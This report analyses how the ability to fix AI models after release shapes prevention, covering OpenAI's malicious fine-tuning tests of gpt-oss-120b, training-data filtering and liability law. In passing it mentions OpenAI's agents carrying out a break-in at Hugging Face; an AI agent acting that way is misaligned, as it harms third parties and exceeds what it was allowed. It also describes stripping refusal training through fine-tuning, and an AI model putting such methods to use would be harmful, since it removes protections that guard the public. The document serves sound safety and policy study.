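The first row matches the paper's main case, with a wait of 24 weeks and a gain of 3.48. The other rows only illustrate how the wait can fall in steps, as it does in the paper.

The laboratory in this game counts the defender's entire welfare as its own. A laboratory that counted only half would act as if its cost of delay were twice as high. In the example, it would wait 16 weeks instead of 24, even if its real cost of delay stayed at 0.05. Landolt and colleagues accept that a laboratory weighing its private costs may wait less time than is best for society.

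The 24 weeks should not be taken as advice for a real release. No public figures exist for the cost of delay, so the paper uses a range of values. Five simulated experts, all running on the same OpenAI model, estimated the chances of success from published tests. The finding that a head start helps defenders is more reliable than the estimate of how long it should be.

The model also leaves out competition between laboratories, which probably makes waiting more expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back training while Anthropic saw no need to pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that both were already releasing some models to selected partners first. If customers switch to whichever company releases next, c rises for both, and each has a reason to shorten its partners' head start.

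In the game, the laboratory also cannot withdraw a model after release. But the provider of a hosted model can close an attacker's account, which limits the damage from releasing too early. As with software patches, that option would make each extra week of waiting less valuable, so a laboratory would choose a shorter wait.

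## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

When the provider of a hosted model finds a dangerous fault, it can edit the model's instructions, roll the model back or close an attacker's account. A developer that has published a model's weights has none of these options for the copies people already have. If easy fixes weaken prevention, we would expect developers of open-weight models to test more carefully than providers of hosted ones. OpenAI tested one open-weight model unusually thoroughly in 2025, but most other developers of open models reported far less testing.

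### Why a corrected version does not replace the old one

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models, in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that it was soon getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The paper contrasts it with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw. The gpt-oss-120b file is about 65 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. Nobody needs an account to run it, so OpenAI doesn't know who has a copy.

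Users can also remove the safeguards. A filter is a separate program, so they can leave it out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, but users can undo that training with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Casper and colleagues report that even methods designed to resist fine-tuning have failed within several hundred training steps. An attack of a few thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have published thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards trained away.

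A corrected version of an open-weight model prevents harm only when users choose to switch to it. Suppose a million people have a copy, 1,000 of them plan to misuse it, and 90% of all users switch to a safer version. If the fault is bad medical advice, the new version removes most of the harm. If the fault is that the model helps with cyberattacks, the harm hardly changes, because the 1,000 will keep the old version. They have a reason to refuse the fix, unlike car owners who ignore a recall, who are mostly busy or careless.

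### What a developer can still do

The developer can ask hosting sites to take a model down. Removal makes the model harder for casual users to find, but anyone with a copy can upload it again under another name. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Casper and colleagues note that such sites struggle to identify models that break their rules. With current methods, tracing every model on the site back to its original would take millions of comparisons. Hidden marks in a model's output can become undetectable after someone fine-tunes the model or merges it with another.

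Licence terms mostly restrain people who have something to lose, such as a company that could be sued, and probably don't deter an anonymous attacker. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a separate usage policy and under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose terms irrevocably allow anyone to use and alter the model.

Warnings help careful users. For example, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI told businesses they might need to add safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models. A safer successor can do more if it also performs better, because many users will then switch to it. Companies that host open models can switch all their customers at once.

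The developer has more control if it delays publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, starting with limited access, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards. During a hosted trial, the developer can still use every remedy that hosting allows. The trial delays the full release, and the developer can't learn from it what people will do once they can alter the weights.

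### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed its open-weight release twice. In June 2025 Altman attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. On July 11, the week before the planned launch, he announced a second delay for more safety tests. Gizmodo quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the models on August 5, about three weeks after the planned July launch.

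Developers usually test the version they plan to release, including its refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI also tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss-120b into, using a method called malicious fine-tuning. The imagined attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. That budget is generous, given that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

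Researchers first rewarded an open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero with little loss of ability. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, the model beat the experts' score of about 20%.

They then trained one copy on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared both with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" risk. A model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. The hacking copy scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

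OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with open models from other developers. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models came close to it, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already get. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably understates what they could do.

Wallace and colleagues say they gave the comparison with existing open models more weight than in previous releases because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. Yet this comparison can justify releasing a dangerous model. Suppose a score of 60 on some test indicates real danger and the best open model scores 40. If each new release beats the last by four points, every developer can say that its model added little, but the fifth release reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and say that developers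 should also consider the absolute risk.

### Criticism of the tests

METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine of them. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six most urgent ones and partly carried out the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI said it had thresholds for biology but did not share them.

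Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how much room for error there was. METR points out that o3 was itself close to "High" and had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology evaluations. The case for release therefore depended heavily on the fourth, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. Neither o3 nor the fine-tuned gpt-oss reached the expert score on that test.

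The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for what METR published. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but says it changed none of its conclusions.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. This weakness becomes more serious over time for an open model than for a hosted one, because the August 2025 weights are still available and attackers can now use them with the tools and training methods of late 2026.

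### Whether the missing remedy raised prevention

OpenAI's July delay of its open-weight model is some of the best evidence that being able to fix a model after release affects how much a company does to prevent failures. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o update even though some of its testers had doubts. It held back the open-weight model for more tests, and its chief executive said this was because the company could not withdraw the model after release.

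Other differences may also have mattered. Altman said releasing an open model was new for the company, and people tend to be careful the first time they do something. The extra tests covered biology and hacking, where failures would be far worse than flattery. The three-week delay was also short, and the evidence for its purpose comes from OpenAI.

The other open-weight developers are a harder test of the theory, because they could not recall their models either. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten text models released in 2025, each the most downloaded from a different leading organisation as of October that year. The table shows how much information five of the reports contained about two kinds of prevention.

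| Model | Developer | Safety filtering of training data | Tests after deliberate tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A full section | Nothing |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | Nothing |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI was the only one of the ten developers to report tampering tests. None of the reports described a staged release or training meant to resist tampering. The other developers may have done work that they didn't report, and the count doesn't measure quality. Still, if irreversibility were enough to make developers test for tampering, more than one of the ten should have reported such tests.

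Reporting was also limited for image and video generators. People now use altered open-weight image models more than any other tool to make synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Yet only two of the reports for models known for their use in deepfakes mentioned filtering training data for safety. The victims in the abuse images are neither the developers' customers nor the models' users.

### Who bears the loss

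In the earlier recall example, a remedy cut the cost of a failure from $100 million to $35 million, so the firm stopped paying $8 million to halve a 20% chance of failure. An open-weight developer has no such remedy, so a failure costs the full $100 million. Halving the chance of failure then saves $10 million on average, which is more than the $8 million it costs, but the developer gets that saving only if it has to pay for the harm.

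| Developer | What a failure costs it | What prevention saves it | Does it pay $8 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with the remedy, bears all remaining costs | $35 million | $3.5 million | No |
| Open-weight, bears all the harm | $100 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Open-weight, bears a tenth of the harm | $10 million | $1 million | No |

In this example, an open-weight developer spends money on prevention only if it bears at least 80% of the harm. If it bears less than 35%, it has even less reason than the hosted developer to prevent a failure, although it cannot repair one.

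Developers of open models may well bear a small share of the harm from their models' failures. Several companies may alter a model before it causes harm, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it harder to decide who is accountable. The developer often can't see how people use the model, and it loses no subscriptions when a free copy fails. Some liability laws also exempt free and open-source software.

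OpenAI probably had more to lose than most, because a disaster involving gpt-oss could have driven customers away from ChatGPT. This may help explain why OpenAI tested more, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Google and Alibaba also have large businesses to protect.

### Building protection into the weights

Because users can strip out refusals, researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by filtering the model's training text. (This is not the O'Brien who catalogued remedies for deployed models.) Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents are not flagged and are kept. A small language model then checks the flagged documents and removes those that seem dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the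 computing power used to train the main model.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, on filtered and unfiltered text. The strictest filter skipped the second check and removed every document that failed the first, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on tests of the dangerous topics and equally well on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

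A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, such as a scientific paper found through a search tool. A second defence, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics, reduced this problem, but every combination of defences failed when O'Brien, Casper and colleagues both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information. They also consider 10,000 training steps a modest number, because someone who can run 100 can usually run thousands more. Good training material may be a bigger obstacle, since the questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. The models were small and the tests were multiple-choice, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

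Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, because few documents contain it. It seems not to work for general tendencies such as using toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. The two findings are compatible, because half of a large dataset may still be plenty to learn from, while *Deep Ignorance* removed almost everything its filter caught. OpenAI also screened out hazardous text, but the comparison with o4-mini tested only the halving.

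A newer method is meant to preserve the benefits of such knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small removable modules to a model and train each one mainly on a single sensitive subject, such as virology. Deleting the virology module removes most of what the model learned about virology. In a model with 800 million parameters, deletion worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and fine-tuning did not easily restore the knowledge.

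A developer could use this method to publish the weights without the module and host the complete model for approved laboratories. One training run could produce five versions of the model, which would take five runs with filtering. The research company AE Studio developed the method with Anthropic, which has not used it in its products. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and larger models still retained more knowledge of the removed subject than smaller ones did.

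The low cost of filtering matters as much as its strength. If filtering had taken 1% of the computing power used to train gpt-oss-120b, it would have cost about $42,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, plus staff time. In the recall example, if prevention cost $800,000 instead of $8 million, even the developer that bears a tenth of the harm would pay for it. Cheaper prevention can therefore succeed where incentives are weak. But a developer has to filter before training, and if it later finds that the filter missed something, it may have to retrain the model from scratch.

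Outsiders rarely know how much filtering a company does. A researcher told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

### The case for releasing weights

Open weights let outsiders look for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. Independent researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to study the safety of a model near the frontier without needing the company's permission. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* also required full access to the weights. This scrutiny comes after release, but it can help developers, including those at other companies, prevent failures in their next models.

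Users can also make their own repairs. Arif and colleagues, researchers outside Meta, built patches against toxic language for Llama 2 that anyone with the weights could use. A hospital with an open model can correct a fault in its own copy without waiting for the developer, and keep the old version if an update makes things worse.

Because open models can't be recalled, their users are also protected from suddenly losing access. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access because of an order to one company. A business with its own copy of an open model would have kept working. A rule that made open models recallable would remove this protection, which is part of their value.

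These benefits are strongest for models that can't do much damage. For more dangerous models, the risk of open release has so far been reduced somewhat because open models arrive later than comparable hosted ones. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. That gap gives developers and governments time to discover what models of a given ability can do while providers can still switch them off. As the gap narrows, they have less warning.

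### The dispute in July 2026

The gap looked much smaller after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of leading American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's release led dozens of companies to sign a letter urging the American government not to restrict open weights. Microsoft organised the letter, dated July 24. By early August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

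Anthropic did not sign, and on July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's view in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he wrote that open models may carry more risk than closed ones because developers can't easily apply safeguards, monitor use or withdraw the weights. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

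Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years. Landolt and colleagues similarly estimated that, for software flaws, giving both sides a new model at once saved the attacker more time than the defender.

Supporters of open release reply that closed models fail too. The letter says that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", because outsiders can breach or misuse them. Nvidia said the same day as Anthropic's statement, though not clearly in answer to it, that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems", as quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face that month supports this, because the models responsible belonged to OpenAI, which had not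 published their weights.

Critics also doubt the motives of companies that develop closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that these companies benefit when open models face more scrutiny. Anthropic sells access to hosted models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so both companies' arguments deserve the same caution.

Nvidia is right that both open and closed models can cause harm, but a developer can withdraw only the closed ones. OpenAI could shut its agents down once it understood what they had done. If the weights of those models had been public, it could only have warned people.

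Mandatory testing would apply to both kinds of model, regardless of how much of the harm a developer expects to pay for. It would need published pass marks, which METR could not get from OpenAI for gpt-oss. Amodei adds that the tests would have to be global and include China, because weights published in one country are soon available in all the others.

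## Liability rules that shift the balance

A developer that pays for little of the harm its model causes has little reason to prevent it, whether or not it can repair the model later. Liability law can make the developer pay more. American product liability usually applies only after someone is hurt, but as Lawfare explains, the threat of damages is supposed to make companies test their products before selling them. The same threat can discourage a company from fixing a fault it discovers later, because victims can learn from the fix whom to sue.

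### When a recall invites lawsuits

When Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug Baycol in August 2001, the label already carried a warning, but nobody had sued the company over the drug. Within a year, Bayer faced nearly 15,000 lawsuits. Merck also faced thousands of lawsuits after it withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004. Early studies had suggested a risk to the heart, but Merck kept selling the drug, with updated warnings, until a new study confirmed the danger.

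Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that manufacturers recall too few products, and recall them too late, because they fear that a recall will set off many lawsuits. A recall can alert past customers who had blamed their heart attacks, for example, on something else, and juries tend to treat it as an admission of fault. Some of the people who then sue would have had a heart attack anyway.

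In Ben-Shahar's model, a maker privately learns that a product it already sells may be dangerous. Let V be the value of another year's sales, q the chance that the product is harmful, and H the cost of a year's injuries of the relevant kind if it is. The product causes a share s of those injuries, and the maker has already sold it for a years. If the maker keeps selling, it pays only for injuries the product caused. If it recalls the product, every past customer with that kind of injury sues and wins. The maker therefore recalls the product only if

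V < q·H·(s·(1 + a) − a).

For society, a recall is worthwhile whenever V < q·H·s, which is a looser condition if some of the injuries have other causes.

Suppose the maker is certain that its product is harmful. Each year's customers suffer $100 million of heart attacks, and the product causes 80% of them. Another year's sales would bring in $70 million but do $80 million of harm, so the product should come off the market. But if the maker has already sold it for a year, continuing for another year would cost it $90 million ($160 million in damages less $70 million in revenue). A recall would cost $100 million, because all of last year's heart attack victims would sue, so the maker keeps selling.

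The maker's incentive to recall a product weakens the longer it has been selling it. After three months of sales, a recall would cost the maker $25 million and continuing would cost $30 million, so it would recall the product. After four years, it would keep selling even if another year's sales were worth only a dollar. In 1974 the California Supreme Court expected the opposite, reasoning that a maker's growing exposure to lawsuits would push it to act. In Ben-Shahar's model, that is true only if the recall does not increase the number of successful claims.

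Makers also have too little reason to investigate. Suppose the product in the example has a 50% chance of being harmful and another year's sales are worth $50 million. A study that showed whether it is harmful would be worth $15 million to society but only $5 million to the maker, because a recall would cost the maker so much. The maker would therefore refuse to pay $10 million for the study.

The rule can discourage repair, but the extra lawsuits it allows also give the maker more reason to test before launch. In the first example, a harmful product costs the maker $10 million more than if only people injured by the product could sue. Ben-Shahar adds that a maker who foresees the problem may wait too long to launch a useful product.

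The model is most worrying for AI when a fault has gone unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update after three days, when few people had grounds to sue. A provider that discovers its chatbot has been giving bad medical advice for two years has much more to lose by announcing a fix. Showing that a chatbot caused someone's decision is also hard, so many victims may never sue unless the company admits a fault.

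### Rules that protect companies when they repair

One solution is to reduce damages after a recall. If courts in the example awarded 80% of each claim, the recall would cost the maker $80 million instead of $100 million, and the maker would go ahead with it. But a court rarely knows what share of the injuries the product caused.

Ben-Shahar's more practical answer is Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied. It bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure, such as a recall or redesign, as proof that the company was negligent or the product defective. In the model, if the rule stops a recall from increasing the number of successful claims, the maker recalls the product exactly when it should. Partial protection can be enough. If 85% of the heart attack victims won their claims after a recall, the maker would pay $85 million, still less than the $90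 million cost of staying on the market.

The rule still lets plaintiffs use a later repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. Many American courts also allow evidence from a company's own investigation of what went wrong. OpenAI admitted in its account of the flattering update that it had discussed the risk beforehand and had no test for it, which could help a plaintiff. A company worried about such evidence can roll back a model but explain very little, so other developers learn less from the failure.

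Liability rules also determine whether a recall ends the maker's liability to customers who ignore it. *Product Recall and Liability* (Hua, 2011) compares three rules. With no duty to return, customers can claim the same compensation whether or not they respond, so the maker may recall too rarely or offer too little for the trouble of returning the product. With a full duty, customers who ignore the recall lose their claims. More of them respond, but handling the extra returns can make the maker less willing to start a recall. A partial duty reduces the maker's liability to customers who ignore the recall but doesn't end it. Hua found that a full duty may or may not produce more recalls or a better result for society.

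A hypothetical example shows why it can go either way. Half of a product's buyers use it heavily and each face $200 of expected harm. The other half each face $10. Contacting buyers costs the maker $20 per unit sold, and each repair costs $100. Without a recall, the maker expects to pay an average of $105 per unit in compensation.

| Who responds to the recall | With no duty to return | With a full duty to return |
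|---|---|---|
| Heavy users respond anyway; the duty brings in everyone else | $75, so the maker recalls | $120, so it does not |
| A tenth of heavy users respond anyway; the duty brings in the rest of them | $120, so the maker does not recall | $70, so it does |

A duty to return a recalled product makes sense only when the person who ignores the recall is the one who may be hurt. If publishing a corrected open-weight model ended the developer's liability for old copies, the developer would have an almost free remedy, but people who wanted to misuse the old version would keep it. Their victims would have had no chance to respond to the recall.

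### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, extends strict liability to software. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service from December 9, 2026. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. The directive removes this defence when the product was still under the manufacturer's control and the defect came from the product's software, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A provider that hosts its own model therefore stays responsible for faults it introduces later and for safety fixes it fails to make. Both failures and slow repairs cost the provider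 more under this rule, because it owes compensation to everyone a fault injures before it is fixed.

The directive has no equivalent of Rule 407. When judges decide whether a product was defective, they must consider any recall or other safety measure by the company or a public authority. But they can't find a product defective solely because a better version or an update came out later. A quiet improvement may therefore carry less legal risk for the company than an announced recall, and Ben-Shahar's model suggests that companies will exploit this difference.

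Other parts of the directive weaken that incentive by making it easier to sue without a recall. A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. The court will presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies can rebut all these presumptions. In Ben-Shahar's model, a company gains less from staying silent as more victims can identify the cause of their injuries on their own.

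A company can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at release or while it controlled the product. It isn't enough that the company didn't know. This defence looks weak for a fault like ChatGPT's flattery, which a simple test could have found, but it may work better for abilities that no existing test can detect. Finland plans to keep excluding the defence altogether, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

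The law covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but excludes professional data and property used only for work. Any injured person can claim, including bystanders, and the company can't use its terms of service to avoid liability. The law also removes the old €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so small losses spread over many users can add up to a significant cost.

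The directive would not cover much of the harm in the cases so far. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that it covers harm to people from AI agents but not lost money, and cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Someone who quit a job on ChatGPT's advice could not claim the lost salary. Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, so Hugging Face could not use it against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in. A developer is also not liable under it for a product it never released or put into service, which might protect the developer when a prototype does harm during a test.

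A second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to make it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

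The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Giving a product away in the course of business still counts as commercial, so a company such as OpenAI or Alibaba probably can't escape liability just by releasing an open-weight model for free. Januschewsky tentatively concludes the same about free tools on a company's website.

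Courts will also have to decide whether a developer still controls an open-weight model when it can publish a correction but can't install it. If they decide it doesn't, the developer would be liable for defects present at release but perhaps not for failing to fix them later. That would favour prevention, but it would also give the developer less reason to publish a fix. Anyone who substantially alters a model outside the developer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability, but someone who removes the safeguards and posts the result anonymously probably won't pay any compensation.

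All 27 member states are supposed to have the directive in national law by December 9. About three months before that deadline, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 that had drafts, and 12 that had taken early steps or made no visible progress. Germany passed its law on October 8. Austria had published a draft, but as of December 4, Januschewsky found no government bill before its parliament. At least four states have therefore adopted the directive, and the number may be higher because Slovakia and the Netherlands were close. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company.

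The change also gives providers a reason to avoid retraining models already in use. Products released before December 9 stay under the old rules, but Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that substantially modifying or updating them may bring them under the new law. Retraining an old model to repair a serious fault could therefore increase its provider's liability, while adding a small filter might not. This problem should fade as providers retire their older models.

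Nobody yet knows how much the directive will cost developers. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects its practical effect to become clear only after the first court decisions, especially on when a software error entitles someone to compensation.

### European duties to fix products

Two other European laws impose duties on companies even if no victim sues. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products, including apps, and the AI Act covers AI systems and the models they use.

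| Law and duty | Date | What it makes costlier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Since September 11, 2026 | Failure and slow reporting |
| Cyber Resilience Act: design securely and supply updates | From December 11, 2027 | Poor design and slow repair |
| AI Act: test the most capable general-purpose models and report serious incidents | Since August 2, 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2, 2026 | Poor testing and slow response |
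| AI Act: test and correct high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products | Poor testing and slow repair |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to both prevent and fix security flaws. They must assess security risks during design and may not sell a product with a known flaw that attackers can exploit. They must then fix flaws without delay for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

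*Sell First, Fix Later* models a vendor that chooses how much to patch. A law requiring years of updates would change the vendor's calculation. Suppose each flaw costs $200,000 to fix after release, and testing can remove 20 flaws beforehand. Testing saves the vendor $2 million in repairs if it would otherwise fix only half of those flaws, but $4 million if the law requires it to fix them all. A duty to repair can therefore increase prevention if repairs are expensive enough to affect how much the vendor tests.

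For now, only the reporting duties apply, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) explains. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available, so the reporting rule sets no deadline for the fix.

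The act deals only with security. It would apply to a flaw in a chatbot's app that let someone steal users' conversations, but not to dangerous medical advice from the chatbot. It also generally doesn't cover software that people use only through a website.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system immediately once they have reason to think it breaks the act's requirements. They must also manage risks and test the system before selling it. These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months for most high-risk uses and by a year for AI built into regulated products.

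The delay does not affect general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable models must already test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. Since August the Commission has been able to demand safeguards, restrict a model, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with $30 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $900 million.

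OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how its safety practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's new law. The framework covers both risk assessment before release and incident response. But OpenAI said its internal practices already went beyond what the law required, so the rules may have changed the company's documentation more than its spending.

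### American lawsuits, bills and reporting rules

The United States has no single AI liability law, so most of the pressure comes from lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI defends its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

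These lawsuits make failures more expensive, but their effect on testing depends on what the states can prove. If OpenAI has to pay because its product was dangerous, it has more reason to make the next one safer. But if it has to pay for exaggerating ChatGPT's safety, it could test more or simply make weaker safety claims.

A court might also decide that a chatbot isn't legally a product. In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complains that developers argue this when people sue them under state product liability laws. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products. It would let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings.

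The institute has written its own model bill, which would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. In the text, Tsalidis argues that developers often use contracts to shift liability to the companies that build on their models, which have limited ability to test or safeguard them. Such a developer resembles the open-weight developer in the earlier example, which bore a tenth of the harm and refused to pay $8 million for prevention. Making it liable as a manufacturer could change that decision, but only if the law also stops it from passing the liability on to its customers.

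In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes developing the law of negligence instead. Courts would let people claim for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This would cover some of the losses that Europe's directive leaves out. Courts would also adopt a malfunction rule like the one in product liability, so victims would not have to identify the exact mistake in the model's development.

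California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deceives its developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

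The act mostly penalizes concealment. A developer could be fined for reporting an incident late, but the act sets no deadline for repairing the model. A fault such as ChatGPT's flattery would not normally count as a critical incident. The state also keeps individual reports out of its public records, so the reports put less public pressure on developers than Waymo's recall filings put on Waymo.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models

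The strongest American intervention so far came from export controls. The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government fully lifted the order on July 1, after the company had added safeguards.

The order made slow repair costly because Anthropic lost sales every day until the government was satisfied. If the two models earned $20 million a day, the 19 days would have cost Anthropic $380 million. A developer that saw a 10% chance of a similar order would be willing to spend up to $38 million to avoid it.

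A developer can turn that willingness into better testing only if it knows what would satisfy the government. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, explains that a June executive order called only for a voluntary framework under which officials could see top models up to 30 days before release. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

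If developers can't tell which tests the government cares about, they may spend money on lobbying or early briefings for officials instead of on testing. They may also hold back a useful model that the government would have allowed. A published standard would encourage more prevention, even with a smaller penalty for missing it.

### Why extreme harm escapes liability

Liability gives a company much less reason to prevent a failure that could do more harm than the company could ever pay for. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-10,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The harm averages $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own losses average only $5 million a year. It would not spend $6 million a year to remove the risk, even though the average harm to society is 200 times its own average loss.

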